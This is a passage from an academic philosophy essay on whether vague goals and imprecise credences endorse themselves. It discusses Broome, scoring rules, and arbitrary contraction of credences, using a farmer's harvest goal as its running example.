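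Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, imagines a row of churches, each slightly more impressive than the next, running from St Peter's in Rome to a plain village chapel, and compares each with Stonehenge. St Peter's is more impressive than Stonehenge, and Stonehenge is more impressive than the chapel, but for some churches in between the comparison has no determinate answer. If this is vagueness, which Broome calls soft indeterminacy, it is neither true nor false that such a church is more impressive than Stonehenge. If it is what he calls hard indeterminacy, it is false that the church is more impressive, false that Stonehenge is, and false that they are equal.

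We can't tell from a set of functions whether disagreement among them represents indeterminacy or a gap. Amartya Sen, for example, counts one social arrangement as better than another if it comes out ahead on every acceptable way of weighing different people's interests. Broome points out that Sen doesn't say what follows when the weightings disagree. A supervaluationist would say it is then indeterminate which arrangement is better, while someone who believes in gaps would say neither is better.

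For the farmer, the two interpretations give these results:

| Claim | If her goal is vague | If her values have gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Some sharpening is best | True, but of no definite angle | False |
| Sharpening to 45° is best | Indeterminate | False |
| Sharpening to 45° is better than arbitrary picking | True | True |
| Sharpening to 30° is better than the grain-only goal | True | True |
| If the only two functions are grain alone and fruit alone, something is better than the 45° compromise | True, but of no definite option | False |

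If her values have gaps, sharpening to 45° changes her goal, because her successor will hold that an even mixture is better than the grain-heavy harvest, which is false by her present values. The change is smaller than replacement usually makes, since sharpening keeps all her existing preferences. She can still defend sharpening to 45° on the ground that no other option is better, which is the test that maximality uses. But she no longer has a duty with no definite target, because it isn't true that some sharpening is best.

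An outside goal is also harder to reject if the values have gaps. With a vague goal, each function only has to rank some option above the replacement, possibly a different option for each. With gaps, a single option must be better than the replacement on every function. The projection theorem provides such an option when its conditions hold. So the farmer can reject the grain-only goal on either interpretation, but if her values have gaps, she can't use the disagreement between two extreme functions to reject a compromise between them.

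Broome argues that ordinary comparisons are vague. His main premise is the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. He imagines awarding a new suburb of Canberra to the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have one, with Exe and Wye as the candidates. If it is false that Wye is greater, but not false that Exe is, the suburb should obviously go to Exe. Broome thinks this could be obvious only if Exe were greater.

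The principle implies that a gap can't have vague edges. Suppose a church is near the upper edge of the supposed gap, so it is false that Stonehenge is more impressive than the church. If it is also false that the church is more impressive than Stonehenge, the church is inside the gap. If that isn't false, the principle implies that the church is more impressive, so it is outside the gap. The church therefore can't be a borderline case, and Broome finds it implausible that one comparison is true and the next one along the row is false. His own view also has a sharp edge, between comparisons that are true and those that are indeterminate. He admits that this is paradoxical but considers it the lesser evil.

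The principle is disputed. Carlson, in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004), calls it dubious and therefore finds Broome's argument unconvincing. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009), describes a model that allows both gaps and vagueness. Elson defends the vagueness view without relying on the principle.

We may not need a general answer to interpret a particular goal. If the farmer has never decided what "a good harvest" means, the vagueness interpretation fits her well. If she has thought carefully and concluded that neither the grain-heavy nor the fruit-heavy harvest is better, and that they aren't equal, she believes there is a gap, and sharpening her goal would overrule that judgment.

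### Goals that conflict with themselves

An incoherent goal contains comparisons that conflict, not just comparisons left open as in a vague goal. Suppose the farmer considers a tonne of grain exactly as good as one tonne of fruit and also exactly as good as two. Both can hold only if grain and fruit each have zero weight. Every successor then scores the same, so those weights give her no more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent.

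If her preferences run in a circle, like those of the traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago, no utility function fits them and the admissible set is empty. Every statement is trivially true on all members of an empty set, so both "I should switch to tulips" and "I should not switch to tulips" would be supertrue. Fine avoids this by requiring at least one precisification, which means the theory doesn't apply to her.

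The traveller preferred each city to the one she had just left by enough to pay the fare, so by her own preferences each move was an improvement. Yet she ended up where she started with less money, which is the usual argument for becoming coherent. She can treat that loss as a reason to reform only if she trusts her comparison of the start and the end more than her comparisons between the cities, and her preferences give her no reason to do so.

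The traveller can break the circle by dropping any one of her three preferences, but that means giving up a definite preference, whereas a farmer with a vague goal can sharpen it without giving up any. The traveller would first have to decide which preference to drop, and her existing goal doesn't determine which. She would have a set of admissible functions, and a goal she could sharpen, only after making that decision.

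## The same argument about beliefs

Philosophers studied self-endorsement in beliefs before anyone applied it to vague goals. A credence is a degree of belief, such as 60% confidence that it will rain. It can be imprecise, covering a range such as 40% to 60%. A set of probability functions represents an imprecise credence, much as a set of utility functions represents the farmer's goal. If sharpening an imprecise credence arbitrarily is a mistake, the same problem might apply to sharpening a vague goal.

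### Magazines that review magazines

The older argument comes from David Lewis's "Immodest Inductive Methods" (1971). As Horowitz (2026) retells it in *Guesswork*, Lewis imagines magazines that review consumer products and also one another. Suppose one magazine recommends a rival that disagrees with it about toasters. A reader who follows the first magazine's advice then gets one answer from its toaster page and another from the rival. Lewis called a method immodest if it rates itself best, and argued that a method we can trust must at least be immodest.

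Immodesty alone doesn't make a magazine trustworthy, since a useless magazine can also recommend itself, just as the tulip function ranks its own maximiser first. Horowitz adds that the immodesty requirement holds only among magazines that test the same products with the same information, since a magazine can sensibly recommend a rival with a bigger laboratory.

To apply the idea to credences, we need a measure of accuracy. The Brier score penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.6 can work out the expected penalty for any credence q:

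0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q² = 0.24 + (q − 0.6)².

This is lowest when q is 0.6. Likewise, if we calculate with any other starting credence, that credence has the highest expected accuracy. A score with this property is called strictly proper. The extra penalty, (q − 0.6)², corresponds to the farmer's regret.

Other scores lack this property. If the penalty is the plain distance from the truth, the expected penalty is 0.6 − 0.2q, so a person with credence 0.6 should want to be certain of rain.

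| Credence in rain | Expected penalty, squared distance | Expected penalty, plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

So credences endorse themselves only if we choose the right kind of score, whereas a successor that maximises u does best by u because of how it chooses. Pettigrew and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their results on picking strategies by judging credences by the choices they lead to. Pérez Carballo (2023), in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*, notes that immodesty alone doesn't justify strictly proper scores, because it requires only that a person's way of valuing accuracy favour the credences she has now. To justify them we have to add, for example, that her values should never by themselves rule out a coherent set of credences.

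Pérez Carballo also shows that no reasonable score makes every credence function rank itself above all others when the others may cover different questions. Under the Brier score, for example, a person with credence 0.6 in rain expects a penalty of 0.24, but she would get no penalty if she had no opinion about rain. The farmer's proof had a similar limit, because it required all successors to face the same menus.

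### Scoring a set of credences

Now suppose the credence in rain is the whole range from 0.4 to 0.6. If we use the Brier score and calculate expected accuracy from any one credence in the range, that credence has the highest expected accuracy. We also have to score the range as a whole to find out whether it endorses itself.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous numerical score is strictly proper for such ranges. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalised the theorem in *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (2016). They assume that accuracy depends only on the credence and the truth, that similar ranges get similar scores, and that a person who regards one state as rational must also regard as rational any state that is at least as accurate whatever the truth. They add strict immodesty, which requires a rational person to regard only her own state as rational.

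To prove this for a single claim, suppose two different states would get the same score if it rained. One of them does at least as well as the other if it stays dry, so it is at least as accurate whatever happens. A person in the other state would then have to regard the first as rational too, which strict immodesty forbids. So no two states can get the same score if it rains. But a range has two ends that can move separately, so the ranges fill a two-dimensional region, and no continuous rule can assign a different number to every point of such a region.

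Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help, and a discontinuous score could avoid the problem only by being discontinuous almost everywhere. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler therefore give up strict immodesty. They propose that a rational person must regard her own state as rational, but need not regard it as the only rational one. A score that gives each range the penalty of its midpoint meets this weaker requirement, though it counts 0.4–0.6, 0–1 and a precise 0.5 as equally accurate. Under some further conditions, every score that meets the requirement gives each range the same penalty as some precise credence within it.

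Similarly, keeping the farmer's goal vague, with a suitable plan, can tie with sharpening it but can't be the single best option.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler don't see the ties as a problem, because they think imprecision reflects the quality of a person's evidence. Someone who has watched a coin land many times and someone who has never seen it may be equally accurate about the next toss, although the first knows much more about the coin.

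Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, raises a problem for the view that evidence can require imprecise credences. Suppose you know only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 5% and 95%. Many defenders of imprecise credences say that you must then adopt that whole range. But the range for tails is also 5% to 95%, so your state is equally accurate whichever way the coin lands, as is a precise credence of 50%. If the range were more accurate than 50% when the coin landed heads, it would also be more accurate when it landed tails, and 50% would be a bad choice for any coin. The same reasoning rules out 50% being more accurate than the range. So neither state is more accurate than the other, even if accuracy isn't a number.

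So accuracy can't explain why you should adopt the range. It also can't explain why you should have a credence of 50% in heads when you know a coin is fair, since the range would be no less accurate. Schoenfield concludes that if evidence ever makes imprecise credences rational, an interest in accuracy doesn't explain why.

Schoenfield's proofs cover only a claim and its negation, but someone who is unsure how a coin will land usually has opinions about its bias too. Berger and Das, in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision* (2020), extend the result to richer sets of opinions, assuming that the accuracy of a whole state depends on the accuracy of each opinion in it. On that assumption, every imprecise state has an equally accurate precise counterpart, and many imprecise states that seem permissible are less accurate than some precise state however things turn out.

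### Changing one's mind without evidence

If accuracy doesn't favour either kind of state, a person could apparently move between them as she liked. *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* (Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, 2022) examines two such moves. A person contracts if she moves, without new evidence, from a set of credences to one member of it, and dilates if she moves from a precise credence to a set that contains it. Sharpening a goal corresponds to contracting.

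Allowing both moves leads to absurdity. In one example, Delia has a credence of 10% that there is intelligent life on other planets, but would enjoy believing in it. She dilates her credence to the full range from 0% to 100%, then contracts it to 90%. Her evidence hasn't changed, so at least one of these steps must be irrational.

Builes and colleagues think the first step is wrong. They judge credences by which guesses the credences allow when a person has to choose between answers, not by a numerical score. A guess is forbidden if and only if the person is more confident in some other answer. For someone with a set of credences, being more confident in another answer means that every credence in the set gives it a higher probability, so this rule is maximality applied to guesses.

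Suppose your credence in rain is 0.4, and you must guess either that it will rain or that a fair coin will land heads. You may guess only heads. If your credence dilates to the range from 0.3 to 0.7, you may also guess rain, because some values in that range make rain more likely than heads. But rain is the worse guess by your present credence.

This happens in general. A set allows every guess that any of its members allows, because it forbids a guess only when all of them do. It also allows at least one guess that a given member forbids. For instance, suppose one member puts rain at 0.5 and another at 0.6, and someone must guess either that it will rain or that a coin with a 55% chance of heads will land heads. The member at 0.5 allows only heads, but the set allows both guesses because the member at 0.6 allows rain. So someone with a precise credence can only expect dilating to add worse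 guesses.

The same facts protect contracting from objections based on accuracy. Such an objection would require a question on which keeping the whole set had higher expected accuracy according to every member of it. This is never true according to the member a person is moving to, since keeping the set only adds guesses that are worse by that member's standard. Builes and colleagues give the example of two friends planning an evening. One enjoys almost anything, and the other enjoys little besides Cheerios and baseball. The easygoing friend can let the fussy one decide, but the fussy one has reason not to let the easygoing one decide.

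Horowitz still holds that, on the guessing account, someone with an imprecise credence has no reason to prefer it to certain precise ones. She presents immodesty as a requirement on rational credences that are rich enough. Two people whose only opinions are about rain, with credences of 0.8 and 0.6, would make the same guess, so neither has reason to prefer their own credence. Similarly, successors at 30° and 20° tied when a seed shortage left only two possible harvests.

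### The same asymmetry in goals

The argument works for the farmer if we replace guesses with choices. A successor that keeps the whole range may grow anything that a successor at 30° would grow, but it may also grow harvests that the function at 30° ranks lower. The function at 30° therefore never ranks keeping the range above sharpening to 30°, so maximality permits the sharpening, as before.

Once she has sharpened to 30°, though, she has reason not to become vague again, because arbitrary picking would lower her score from 10 to 9.55 by the only function she now has. This also blocks the farmer's version of Delia's route, which would go from 30° to 60° by way of the full range and end in a loss of 1.34 by the function at 30°.

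Builes and colleagues conclude that contracting is permitted but not required, because they judge each guess separately and deliberately don't add guesses up. If we add them up, staying imprecise can look worse. Suppose a person whose probability for rain ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 must guess between rain and heads on a coin whose chance of heads, b, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When her range allows both answers, she picks one at random. If she contracted to 0.5, she would guess rain when b was below 0.5 and heads when it was above. According to every member of her set, contracting would raise her chance of a true guess by half a percentage point. As with the farmer's arbitrary picking, the loss comes from choosing at random, and a suitable plan would avoid it.

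A practical objection to contracting is that it can lead you to take what may seem a bad risk. Suppose one of two restaurants is superb (worth 10) and the other terrible (worth 0), but you don't know which, and a third is reliably good (worth 5.5). Your credence that the first is the superb one ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. If you contract to 0.6, the first restaurant has an expected value of 6, so you choose it over the third.

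Builes and colleagues favour what amounts to E-admissibility. They reply that the risk was already permissible on the member at 0.6 before you contracted, so contracting permits nothing new. But under a cautious rule such as Γ-maximin, the first restaurant is forbidden before you contract, because its worst expected value is 4, and allowed afterwards. Such a rule can therefore give you a practical reason to stay imprecise, even though you would lose no accuracy by contracting.

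### Truth, evidence and whim

Blocking Delia's first step doesn't remove all the discomfort. If she had started with the full range from 0 to 1, the guessing account would let her contract to 90% because she liked the idea of aliens. Builes and colleagues accept this but expect many readers to find it unintuitive. They also see a possible benefit, since a newborn with no evidence about whether its senses were reliable could rationally settle on trusting them and so escape scepticism, though it could also settle on distrusting them.

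Still, there is good reason to object to Delia's contraction, because her credence is about whether aliens exist and she has acquired no evidence that they do. James Joyce, whom Schoenfield quotes, objects even to a credence of 50% about a coin of unknown bias, because it treats some possible biases as if the evidence had ruled them out. A credence of 90% adopted on a whim seems worse. If the coin's true chance of landing heads is 10%, a person with that credence in heads would pay up to 90p for a bet worth 10p. Joyce holds that rules of evidence serve accuracy, so Schoenfield's result is awkward for him. The objection is easier to defend if respecting evidence matters in its own right.

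The farmer who sharpens to 60° makes no comparable mistake. If her goal really leaves the value of fruit open, there is no correct exchange rate for her to miss and no evidence about one for her to ignore. An evidential ban on contracting would therefore not rule out sharpening vague goals. Builes and colleagues start from a similar contrast when they remark that preferences may plausibly shift for arbitrary reasons and ask why beliefs may not.

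Horowitz points to another difference, between credences and actions. She argues that a rational person should regard her own credence as uniquely the best for accuracy. If another credence looked just as good to her, some credence between the two should look better still. But there is nothing halfway between taking an umbrella and leaving it at home, so it can be rational to pick either one arbitrarily. Goals can resemble credences or actions in this respect, depending on the menu. On the full plot, the function at 45° scores the successors at 30° and 60° equally, at 9.66, and scores the one halfway between them higher. If the farmer can plant only grain or only fruit, the function at 45° scores all three the same, and choosing among them arbitrarily does no harm by that function.

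The contrast with belief holds only if the goal is vague rather than unknown. Suppose the farmer uses "a good harvest" to mean whatever would best nourish her family. Nutrition might then determine how much fruit is worth a tonne of grain, and the range from 30° to 60° would describe her ignorance of the answer. Choosing 60° on a whim would be like Delia's choosing 90%. The farmer should instead look for evidence, or weigh the possible exchange rates by their probabilities.

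Imprecision can also express a definite judgment. Builes and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to forbid contracting should treat an imprecise credence as a commitment, perhaps to the view that the evidence is deficient. They doubt, however, that this would rule out a precise credence on grounds of accuracy. A farmer who believes that her values have gaps has a similar commitment about value. If she sharpened her goal, she would override that commitment, even though no evidence about the world counts against the angle she chooses.
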